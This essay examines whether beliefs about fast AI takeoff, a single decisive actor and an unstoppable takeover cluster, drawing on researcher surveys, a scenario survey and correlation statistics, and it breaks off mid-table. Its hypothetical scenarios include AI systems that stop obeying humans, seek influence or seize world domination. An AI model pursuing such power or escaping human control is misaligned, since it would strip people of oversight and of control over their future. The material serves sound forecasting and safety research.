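# Do beliefs about a fast AI takeover cluster together? The evidence from surveys, tournaments and report reviews

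## What are the three beliefs, and what would it mean for them to cluster?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, or a small group of people who command them, gain control of the world's future and the rest of humanity cannot win it back. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes, among other possibilities, a single AI project that passes human ability, quickly pulls far ahead of every competitor and then takes over. That story contains three separate beliefs: that AI will go quickly from human-level to vastly superhuman, that one system or group will end up in control, and that nobody will be able to stop its decisive move. A person can consistently accept one of them and reject the others. The beliefs cluster if people who hold one tend to hold the others too. The evidence on whether they do comes from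 surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments and the published reviews of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

### The beliefs, and how each could be true alone

A *fast takeoff* is a passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI in days to about two years, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives two older definitions. Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, with minutes to days as fast, months to years as moderate, and decades to centuries as slow. A range of days to about two years therefore covers his fast category and the shorter part of his moderate one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used economic growth, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles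 over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

The two measures can classify the same events in opposite ways. Suppose that output doubles between 2030 and 2034, that AI reaches human level at the end of 2034 and is far beyond it by early 2036, and that output then doubles again within a year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI goes from human level to far beyond it in little more than a year. Two respondents who both expect this future could therefore give different answers.

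The term *intelligence explosion* is close in meaning to fast takeoff. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They calculate that fully automating AI research could raise the pace of progress tenfold within about a year and a half, if returns to research effort stay at their historical level and no other bottleneck appears.

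A *single decisive actor* is one AI system, or one group with its AI, that ends up in control with no rival able to counterbalance it. People in the field often call this outcome unipolar, and call a future shaped by several powerful AI systems multipolar. The draft paper *The Polarity Problem* is about which of the two to expect. Market dominance alone does not amount to control. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that copies of one very capable program might work for many different owners. The program could then outproduce all of humanity without putting anyone in command.

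An *unstoppable strike* is a move to take control that the rest of the world can neither prevent nor reverse. A *decisive strategic advantage* would make one possible. This is Bostrom's term for an actor's lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. An actor could have this advantage without using it to strike. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because domination may require safety from every present and future counterattack.

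This leaves much room for dispute. In KatjaGrace's reading group, one participant suggested that the United States might have dominated the world in 1945 if it had bombed Soviet cities and quickly rebuilt its stock of weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

Any of the three could hold without the other two. Suppose six laboratories in three countries reach human-level AI within weeks of one another. Their methods leak through publications and departing staff, and a year later all six have far superhuman systems. That is a fast takeoff, but none of the six can overpower the rest. Chan and colleagues allow for something like this, writing that the diffusion of capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

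A single decisive actor could also emerge slowly and without any strike. For example, one state's AI-run industries might outgrow everyone else's over forty years, and its neighbours might join it by treaty, one after another, until it governs the planet. Each country would be able to refuse before signing its treaty.

An unstoppable strike could happen without rapid AI progress or a single winner. For example, AI systems might improve gradually over several decades and come to run banks, power grids and armies for thousands of owners. During a war, many of them stop obeying at once, and people find they can neither switch them off nor manage without them. Humans lose control permanently, but to many systems with separate aims that keep one another in check.

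Well-known participants in the debate also combine the answers in different ways. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* has a yes-or-no grid of their positions. In it, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff" includes an intelligence explosion, a sudden gap between one project and the rest of the world, and a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano's slow takeoff includes only the explosion. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's row has an explosion and a decisive advantage but no sudden gap, though according to a note beside it, he has several scenarios in mind and the row needs splitting. The grid records a wiki editor's reading of these people, which may differ from the answers they would give themselves, but it is enough to show that the combinations have defenders.

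### Three things that people call correlation

The claim that fast takeoff and a single decisive actor "are correlated" can be about the beliefs of a group of people, the probabilities one person assigns, or the world.

Two beliefs *cluster* when people who hold one tend to hold the other as well. In 2014, Katja Grace had the impression that few people believed a single AI project would get to dictate the future, often because they doubted that progress would be fast enough, for instance that one project could become more capable than the whole world in less than a month. She had no count to support this, but a survey could test it.

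Two beliefs are correlated within one person's probabilities when P(B given A), the probability of B if A is true, is higher than P(B), the overall probability of B. Suppose someone gives fast takeoff a probability of 0.4, and gives a single decisive actor 0.6 if takeoff is fast and 0.1 if it is not. Their overall probability of a single actor is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, and learning that takeoff will be fast would double it. Their probability that both are true is 0.24, twice the 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 it would be if the two were independent. In *What are the top priorities in a slow takeoff multipolar world?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum described the same link. The contributor had believed for years in "fast-takeoff and therefore a unipolar world", and moved towards expecting a multipolar world after becoming half-persuaded of slow takeoff.

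Correlation in the world means that A, if it happens, makes B more likely, regardless of what anyone believes. Bostrom proposed that the speed of takeoff affects the gap between competing projects. If one laboratory is six months ahead of another and the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI takes ten years, the follower trails by a twentieth of the journey and the two remain comparable throughout. If the passage takes three months, the leader finishes before the follower begins. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* describes speed as Bostrom's major argument for a decisive strategic advantage, since a takeoff of days or hours would leave existing institutions no time to hold the system back. KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter also lists other influences, including how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulate or seize the winnings, and how hard it is to stay ahead once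 in front.

The link in the world is partly disputed, but some people who reject the conclusion accept the link. Christiano is the clearest example. In a guest passage in KatjaGrace's notes, he argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. In the discussion below it, he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. So the two gave similar answers about B given A, but disagreed about A and therefore about B. In a group of people like them, belief in A would correlate strongly with belief in B because they share similar estimates of the probability of B given A.

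The same pattern can also arise when nobody's reasoning links the beliefs. If half of a group has been influenced by one set of books and half by another, the first half may hold A and B and the second half neither, even though no member thinks that A bears on B. Conversely, if every member gives the probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 from the example above, each of them links the beliefs strongly, but the group shows no measurable clustering because its members don't differ.

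Surveys mostly provide evidence about correlation across people, since they typically collect one answer per question, which analysts then compare across respondents. To measure the links within a person's probabilities, a survey has to ask for a conditional probability directly. Surveys can collect opinions about correlation in the world but cannot measure it. A *bundled question*, which asks for a single answer to several claims at once, cannot show any of these three relationships. The "Superintelligence" scenario in a 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers is an example.

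### The correlation coefficient

The usual measure of clustering is the *correlation coefficient*, a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. For yes-or-no answers it compares the share of people who accept both claims with the share one would expect if the answers were unrelated:

r = [share accepting both − (share accepting A × share accepting B)] / √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

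where a is the share accepting A and b the share accepting B. Let 20 people answer, with 10 accepting A and 10 accepting B. Both shares are 0.5, so unrelated answers would put a quarter of the group, 5 people, in the "both" column, and the bottom of the fraction comes to 0.25.

| Accept both | Accept only A | Accept only B | Accept neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
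| 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the middle row, 8 of the 20 people accept both A and B, a share of 0.4, so the correlation is (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.6. Of those who accept A, 80% also accept B, compared with 20% of those who reject A. Even with a correlation of 0.6, four of the 20 people accept one belief and reject the other. With so few respondents, chance alone could change the correlation a good deal.

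The correlation coefficient can be misleading when one belief is much rarer than the other. If 10 people still accept A but only 4 accept B, and those 4 are all among the 10, then everyone who believes in a single decisive actor also believes in fast takeoff. Yet r is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 0.5, the highest value possible with those totals. A moderate correlation is therefore compatible with one belief being a precondition of the other for everyone in the sample, so it helps to look at the counts as well as the coefficient.

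All three beliefs may follow from a single view of what general intelligence can do, which is one reason to expect them to cluster. Someone who thinks that enough intelligence can rapidly improve itself, outpace every rival and defeat every defence would accept all three. Anyone who expects shortages of materials, time and human cooperation to limit it soon would doubt them all.

Sarma and colleagues describe similar packages of beliefs. Their "scaling maximalist", for example, expects current AI designs to suffice, new AI to spread quickly through the economy, and AI-driven research to shorten the takeoff. They present these packages as idealised points on a spectrum and say that individual experts often hold hybrid views. Measuring clustering requires finding out how common those hybrid views are.

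### What clustering does to averages

Clustering also matters to anyone who wants a group's probability that several things are all true. The tempting shortcut is to take the group's average for each claim and multiply. Let p be a respondent's probability for one claim, and q the same respondent's probability for another, given that the first is true, so that pq is that person's joint probability. Then, across the group,

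mean(pq) = mean(p) × mean(q) + covariance(p, q)

The covariance is the average, over respondents, of (p − mean p) × (q − mean q). It is positive when people who are above average on one claim tend to be above average on the other. The correlation coefficient is the covariance rescaled to fit between -1 and 1. The identity follows from multiplying out the brackets and averaging. It shows that the shortcut is exact only when the covariance is zero, and too low whenever the covariance is positive.

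Suppose half of a group gives each of two claims a probability of 0.8, the other half gives each 0.2, and everybody treats the claims as independent. The mean for each claim is 0.5, so multiplying the means gives 0.25. The joint probability is 0.64 for people in the first half and 0.04 for those in the second, which averages 0.34. The 0.09 difference is the covariance between the two sets of probabilities, 0.3 × 0.3. With three such claims, the gap widens to 0.135, because the mean joint probability is 0.26 (the average of 0.512 and 0.008) and the product of the three means is 0.125.

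In a second group, each person still gives 0.8 or 0.2 to each claim and each claim still averages 0.5, but the answers to the three questions are unrelated across people. An eighth of this group gives 0.8 three times, an eighth gives 0.2 three times, and the remaining three quarters give mixed answers, with joint probabilities of 0.128 or 0.032. The mean joint probability falls to exactly 0.125. The two groups have identical averages on every question, although the clustered group puts about twice as much probability on the whole story. No one in the clustered group gives a forecast near its mean of 0.26, because half the members think the story slightly more likely than not and the other half give it less than one chance in a hundred.

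## What have researcher surveys asked about takeoff speed?

Surveys have asked AI experts about takeoff speed since 2012, and the median respondent has consistently given about a 10% chance that AI will be far better than people within two years of matching them. The surveys up to 2023 did not ask how many actors would end up in control or whether anyone could resist a takeover, so they cover only one of the three beliefs. Some also include questions about very good and very bad outcomes, which look like a usable substitute for questions about the other two.

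### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

From November 2012 into 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a short questionnaire to 549 people. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and give the probability that, within 2 years and within 30 years of it, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The two-year version is nearly a direct question about fast takeoff, and its answer is a probability conditional on HLMI existing.

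The survey's invitees came from four very different groups. PT-AI was a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Its participants were mostly theorists and often sceptical of claims that progress would be easy. The AGI group attended two meetings on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012, and wanted the field to return to that goal. EETN is the Greek association of published AI researchers. TOP100 was a list of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic.

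| Group | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses and did much to raise the overall 30-year figure to 75%. No other group's median went above 60%. Müller and Bostrom counted the response of anyone in more than one group once in each, so there were somewhat fewer than 170 respondents.

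The mean answer to the two-year question was 19%, almost twice the median, with a standard deviation of 24 points, so a minority gave much higher odds than the typical respondent. Because the questions covered only 2 and 30 years, someone who expects the passage to take three years and someone who expects twenty-five could give identical answers to both, though Bostrom classifies the first takeoff as moderate and the second as slow.

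People who think the whole subject is misguided may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom went back to 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. They compared these with the rest only on the expected date of HLMI, so they did not check whether views on takeoff differed.

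In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie also collected estimates of when machines would reach adult human level, but his brief account doesn't cover how quickly they would progress after that.

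### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, from May and June 2016. That survey went to 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences and got 352 replies, a 21% response rate. The second, in 2022, had 738 respondents from the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from October 2023, which covered six venues and got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%.

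Their definition of HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the takeoff period starts later. The endpoint is also more demanding. The 2016 round asked about AI vastly better than humans at all tasks, while Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions. The two sets of answers are therefore only roughly comparable.

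Each of the first three rounds had the same three items on what happens after HLMI:

- **The intelligence explosion argument.** Respondents read a short argument and judged how likely it was to be broadly correct. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, the argument goes, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Within less than five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.
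- **Technological progress.** Respondents gave the chance of a dramatic acceleration in global technological progress by 2 years and by 30 years after HLMI.
- **AI vastly better than humans.** Respondents gave the chance of this at the same two points.

| Median answer (number of respondents) | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
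| Explosive technological progress, 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive technological progress, 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans, 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans, 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

Surprisingly, the takeoff medians stayed the same between the second and third rounds. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that time, and the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047.

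Respondents disagreed widely. In 2016, the middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 25% for vastly better AI within two years, and from 5% to 50% for explosive technological progress. On the argument, 12% chose "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". Half the sample therefore gave the argument at least about an even chance, though the most common answer was "quite unlikely".

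The number of respondents who count as believers in fast takeoff depends heavily on the survey item. Judged by the medians, the typical respondent gives the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, but gives only 20% to explosive progress within two years and 10% to AI vastly better than humans. These answers are compatible. The argument is about what could happen over as long as five years once AI does nearly all research, so someone who finds it broadly correct may doubt that two years would be enough. Technological progress could also speed up because there are very many AI researchers of roughly human ability, even if none is far better than a person.

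Wording matters at least as much. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when HLMI would arrive and others when all occupations would be fully automated, which ought to be nearly the same event. The dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. The takeoff questions all measure time from HLMI, so any vagueness in how respondents understand HLMI also affects their answers to those questions.

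### The round of December 2024, and what has come since

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a summary on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. It kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% date for HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also reports the 10% figure.

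Portfolio's article gives no takeoff figures, so it is unclear whether those medians finally moved along with the dates. It does report AI Impacts' warning that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws its names from.

That could bias the takeoff answers in particular. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people from leading AI laboratories. If the same is true of the whole field, surveys made up mostly of academics understate how many AI researchers expect a fast takeoff. In the 2016 round, 82% of respondents worked in academia. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large the effect is.

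The interviews also come closer than the surveys to covering both speed and control with the same people. Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, and concentration of power was among the most common concerns. The abstract reports these findings separately and does not show whether the researchers who expected explosive growth were also the ones who worried about concentrated power.

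A poll from October 2026 by the news site Cybernews also covered 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists, and another 21% expected it within two years. About 22% said that artificial general intelligence exists, but only 6% said that superintelligence does, so at least 16% must think that the first has arrived and the second has not. I would not put much weight on a news site's poll of this size, but it does point to a problem for future rounds.

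 An item that begins "assume that HLMI exists" means something different to a respondent who thinks it already does.

### Who answered which questions

Müller and Bostrom asked every respondent the same four questions, on promising research approaches, the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), takeoff and long-run impact, so each person's takeoff answer can be paired with their view of the outcome. They did not ask about a single actor or an unstoppable strike.

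AI Impacts kept its surveys short by giving most questions to random subsets of respondents. In 2023, just under 300 of the 2,778 respondents answered each of the three intelligence explosion items. These counts do not show whether the same people answered all three or a different group answered each. If each person saw only one item, the survey cannot show whether the people who accept the intelligence explosion argument are also the ones who expect vastly better AI within two years.

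In the earlier rounds, many people must have answered at least two of the takeoff items. In 2016 the three items drew 232, 225 and 213 answers, a total of 670, in a survey with 352 respondents. In 2022 there were 1,096 answers from 738 people. Those rounds would allow a person-by-person comparison of the takeoff items, but it would only show how consistent people are about takeoff.

Nearly all respondents were asked about outcomes. In 2023, 2,704 people divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, everyone who finished the survey was asked two separate questions about extinction-scale outcomes. So for each takeoff question in 2023, there should be somewhat under 300 people whose answer can be compared with their own estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

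None of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds asked whether one actor would prevail or whether the rest of the world could stop it. The nearest items, all from 2023, are these:

- 1,345 respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, and 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. But fifty such rulers in fifty countries would make a multipolar world, and a rating of concern mixes how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be.
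- 661 respondents gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, with a median of 10%. Many separate AI systems could bring that about as well as one.
- About 650 respondents judged whether at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would take actions to attain power. It was the only one of eleven traits with a median below an even chance, and trying to gain power is a long way from getting all of it.

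Müller and Bostrom write that they posted the raw answers to their survey on a companion website, without names unless respondents chose to give them. AI Impacts lists a reanalysis of the 2023 round with open-source code. AI Impacts (2024) also published Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which is about when advanced AI will arrive and how to combine the forecasts.

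Neither Müller and Bostrom's survey paper nor Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 round reports a correlation between takeoff speed and any other belief about the future, although Müller and Bostrom had the data to correlate fast takeoff with catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom did check whether a preference for some research approach went with particular predictions, and found nothing relevant. Grace and colleagues regressed HLMI dates on respondents' region, seniority, citations and gender, and found a large difference between Asia and North America.

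### What the group averages can show

Without that calculation, one shortcut is to compare the groups in the published tables. The AGI group gave a fast takeoff a 15% chance, and the TOP100 group gave it 5%. If the AGI group also gave higher odds to extreme outcomes, readers might naturally conclude that the beliefs go together. The groups' answers to both questions are below, with "extremely bad" meaning existential catastrophe.

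| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years (median) | Extremely good outcome (mean) | Extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 15% | 28% | 24% |
| PT-AI | 10% | 17% | 18% |
| EETN | 5% | 31% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 20% | 8% |

The odds of fast takeoff and catastrophe match nearly perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98 between the first and last columns of figures. The correlation between fast takeoff and extremely good outcomes is about 0.05, mostly because the Greek researchers gave low odds of fast takeoff but the highest odds of an extremely good outcome. So the table doesn't support a general link between fast takeoff and extreme outcomes, but it seems to strongly support a link with catastrophe.

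The 0.98 is a correlation across four groups, so it doesn't show that the same people hold both beliefs. Suppose two conferences have 20 people each. At the first, 8 people believe in fast takeoff and 8 expect a catastrophe. At the second, 2 people believe in fast takeoff and 2 expect a catastrophe. The first conference is higher on both counts, whether or not the two beliefs are held by the same people. With these totals, the correlation across all 40 people is 1 if the believers in fast takeoff are exactly the people who expect a catastrophe, and −0.33 if nobody holds both beliefs. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual beliefs from group averages the *ecological fallacy*.

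Group membership also explains little of the disagreement in this survey. The group medians for the two-year question lie within 10 points of one another, while the standard deviation across individuals is 24 points. Müller and Bostrom did not publish the group means. If the means were as far apart as the medians, group membership would account for about 3% of the variance in the answers, and if they were twice as far apart, about an eighth. Nearly all of the variation is between people in the same group, and the table doesn't show how it relates to their fears of catastrophe. Finding that out requires comparing each person's answers, as Severin Field did with a different questionnaire in 2025.

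The groups were also far from random samples. People who went to Oxford in 2012 to discuss general AI were unusually interested in it, and seven of them came only for the meeting on its impacts and risks. If a conference attracts some people who expect a rapid takeoff and others who fear a catastrophe for unrelated reasons, the group's average estimates of both will be high.

Even a strong person-by-person correlation in these data would be about fast takeoff and catastrophe, and a catastrophe does not require a single winner.

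Changes in the medians also can't show that beliefs about when HLMI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be are unrelated. Between 2022 and 2023 the expected date of HLMI moved by 13 years while the takeoff medians did not change. But the whole field's dates might have shifted together, with the people who expected HLMI soonest also expecting the fastest takeoff in both years.

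## What does a survey question that bundles the three beliefs show?

In August 2020, three researchers combined a fast takeoff, a single actor and world domination in one answer option and asked AI safety and governance researchers how likely it was. The answers show how plausible this group found the combined scenario compared with other AI catastrophes. They provide almost no evidence about whether the three beliefs cluster, because respondents did not have to judge any of them separately.

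### The survey

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) invited 135 people, most of them at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) replied. Unlike the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys, these respondents worked on AI risk professionally, so most of them probably knew the debate about takeoff well.

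Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then give the probability of each of these scenarios:

- **"Superintelligence".** One hostile AI system takes over, as in the best-known story from Bostrom's book.
- **Part 2 of "What failure looks like"**, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano. Several AI systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
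- **Part 1 of "What failure looks like".** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- **War.** Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI.
- **Misuse.** People deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe.
- **Other scenarios.**

The description of "Superintelligence" is a single sentence, and a respondent has to accept all of it:

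| Words in the scenario | What they require |
|---|---|
| "A single AI system" | One actor ends up in control |
| "quickly becomes" | The rise in ability is fast |
| "sufficiently capable for complete world domination" | The system gains a decisive strategic advantage |
| "goals that are hostile to humanity" | The system is misaligned |
| "very little of what we value" | It uses its advantage, with disastrous results |

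The option contains the three beliefs and two more conditions, and some of its wording fits the beliefs only loosely. It doesn't define "quickly", so one respondent might have had days in mind and another five years. "A single AI system" excludes a takeover by a small group of people using AI, which would presumably count as misuse.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* also loosens the wording, summarising the scenario as ending with "one (or a few)" superintelligent AIs. If any respondents read it that loosely, their answers don't depend on there being a single actor. Clarke and colleagues came to think the scenario's name was probably a mistake, since Bostrom's book describes many scenarios.

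### The results

The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. At least one respondent gave each scenario, including "Superintelligence", a probability of 70% or more.

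Respondents disagreed a good deal, but they had not split into camps that each believed in one scenario. Their estimates for "Superintelligence" differed from the mean by an average of 13 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues calculate that this average would be about 28 points if the respondents formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option.

Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

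### What a low answer can mean

A quarter of the answers for "Superintelligence" were 5% or lower. It would be natural to count these people as sceptics about the three beliefs, but there are many ways to arrive at 5%. Here are four imaginary respondents, all assuming that an AI-caused catastrophe happens and all ignoring the question of hostile goals:

| Respondent | Fast takeoff | Single system, if fast | Can dominate the world, if both | All three |
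|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Ben | 70% | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| Chloe | 70% | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Dev | 37% | 37% | 37% | 5% |

A survey question that bundles the three beliefs would record the same answer from four people with different views. Ana thinks takeoff will be slow, Ben expects many rival systems, Chloe doubts that even a lone superintelligence could overpower everyone else, and Dev has no strong objection to any of the three beliefs.

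How strongly the beliefs cluster depends on how common people like Ana, Ben and Chloe are, and we can't tell how common they are from a median or a quartile for the whole bundle.

### What a high answer can mean

A high answer is a little more informative, because anyone who gives the whole story 70% must, to be coherent, give each of its parts at least 70%. But those probabilities assume that a catastrophe has happened, and they could be very different without that assumption.

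Suppose someone thinks there is only a 10% chance of a fast takeoff, and that a fast takeoff would lead to catastrophe half the time and a slower one 2% of the time. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 6.8%, of which 5 points come from a fast takeoff. They would therefore say that, given a catastrophe, there is a 74% chance that takeoff was fast. So a person who strongly expects a slow takeoff could still give "Superintelligence" one of the highest answers in the survey.

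Respondents also disagreed widely about the overall risk, with estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe ranging from 0.1% to 100% and a median of about 10%, according to Astral Codex Ten, which had access to the unpublished paper. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and assigns 70% of it to "Superintelligence" gives that scenario a 0.07% chance. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and assigns only 10% of it to "Superintelligence" gives it a 5% chance, about seventy times higher. Ranking respondents by their answers to the scenario question would put these two in the wrong order.

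Respondents may also have had different catastrophes in mind. In the discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the survey's definition seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented had it been built in time. The researchers replied that they did mean to include such cases but should have made this clear. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them.

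### Did the field give up on the story?

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution against reading this as a large shift away from the three beliefs. Respondents may have come to think that other scenarios were more likely to happen first, without finding a fast takeoff or the story's other premises any less plausible.

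Someone's answer can fall even if they think Bostrom's scenario is as likely as before. Suppose that in 2014 a person gave an 8% chance to a "Superintelligence" catastrophe and a 2% chance to all other AI catastrophes combined. Their probability of the "Superintelligence" scenario, given a catastrophe, was 80%. By 2020 they still give that scenario 8%, but they have read about wars, misuse and gradual loss of control, and now give the other catastrophes 8% in total. Their answer falls to 50%.

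This probably happened to some extent, because there was far more to read by 2020. Clarke and colleagues note that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. People who joined the field before then had only one detailed scenario to read.

Some respondents surely did come to doubt the premises, but the 69% figure doesn't show which premises they doubted. It would include the Effective Altruism Forum contributor who moved away from fast takeoff and a unipolar world together. It would also include someone who still believed in a fast takeoff but had decided that several companies would reach that point at the same time.

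### Answers that add up to 100%

After Clarke and colleagues published their results, a commenter asked whether respondents who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another. Clarke replied with the correlations between pairs of scenarios and said that there were only weak ones between some of them. The format of the question makes such correlations hard to interpret, so they don't show that views about AI catastrophe are unrelated.

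If the six options cover every possibility and don't overlap, each person's answers should add up to 100%. Anyone who raises one answer has to lower the others, which pushes the correlations below zero even if the underlying beliefs have nothing to do with one another. The size of the push is easy to work out. Suppose there are k options, each with the same variance v across respondents, and let r be the average correlation between pairs. The variance of the total is

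kv + k(k − 1)rv

The total is 100% for everyone, so its variance is zero, and therefore

r = −1/(k − 1)

With six options, the average correlation between options has to be −0.2. Every pair has this correlation if people fall into the six imaginary camps mentioned earlier, each certain of a different option, or if they divide their 100% at random and treat all the options alike. A correlation of zero between two scenarios could therefore mean that people who took one seriously were slightly more likely than expected to take the other seriously.

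The real figure for this survey is uncertain, because several things loosen the constraint:

- **Respondents may have differed more about "other" than about the named scenarios.** If the standard deviation for "other" were twice as large as for each of the rest, the average correlation among the five named scenarios would be about −0.05.
- **Some respondents left gaps.** Clarke and colleagues asked people not to give a probability for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Clarke thought that the correlations might have been stronger without this rule. People have often spent little time on scenarios they find implausible, so the rule may have removed many of the lowest answers.
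- **The scenarios overlap.** Clarke acknowledged this in 2023. The published means add up to somewhere between 100% and 115%, so the total was probably close to 100% but not exactly that for everyone.

The low confidence also matters because random error in people's answers pulls correlations towards zero. If 40% of the variance in each of two answers is random error, a true correlation of 0.6 will show up as 0.36.

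Even a perfect correction for all this would only give correlations between whole scenarios. Suppose some respondents are sure that takeoff will be fast but have no idea whether one system or several will end up dominant. They should divide their probability between "Superintelligence" and a fast scenario with many systems, which they would have to enter under "other". Their belief in a fast takeoff would lead them to raise both answers, but the answers can't total more than 100%, so a higher number for one leaves less for the other.

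### Separating the scenarios

In September 2021, Clarke and Sammy Martin produced a much clearer classification of seven published AI takeover scenarios, using three main variables: whether there is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems come to have the wrong goals. The scenarios cover all four combinations of the first two variables.

| | One system takes over | Many systems take over |
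|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump** | Brain-in-a-box | Flash economy |
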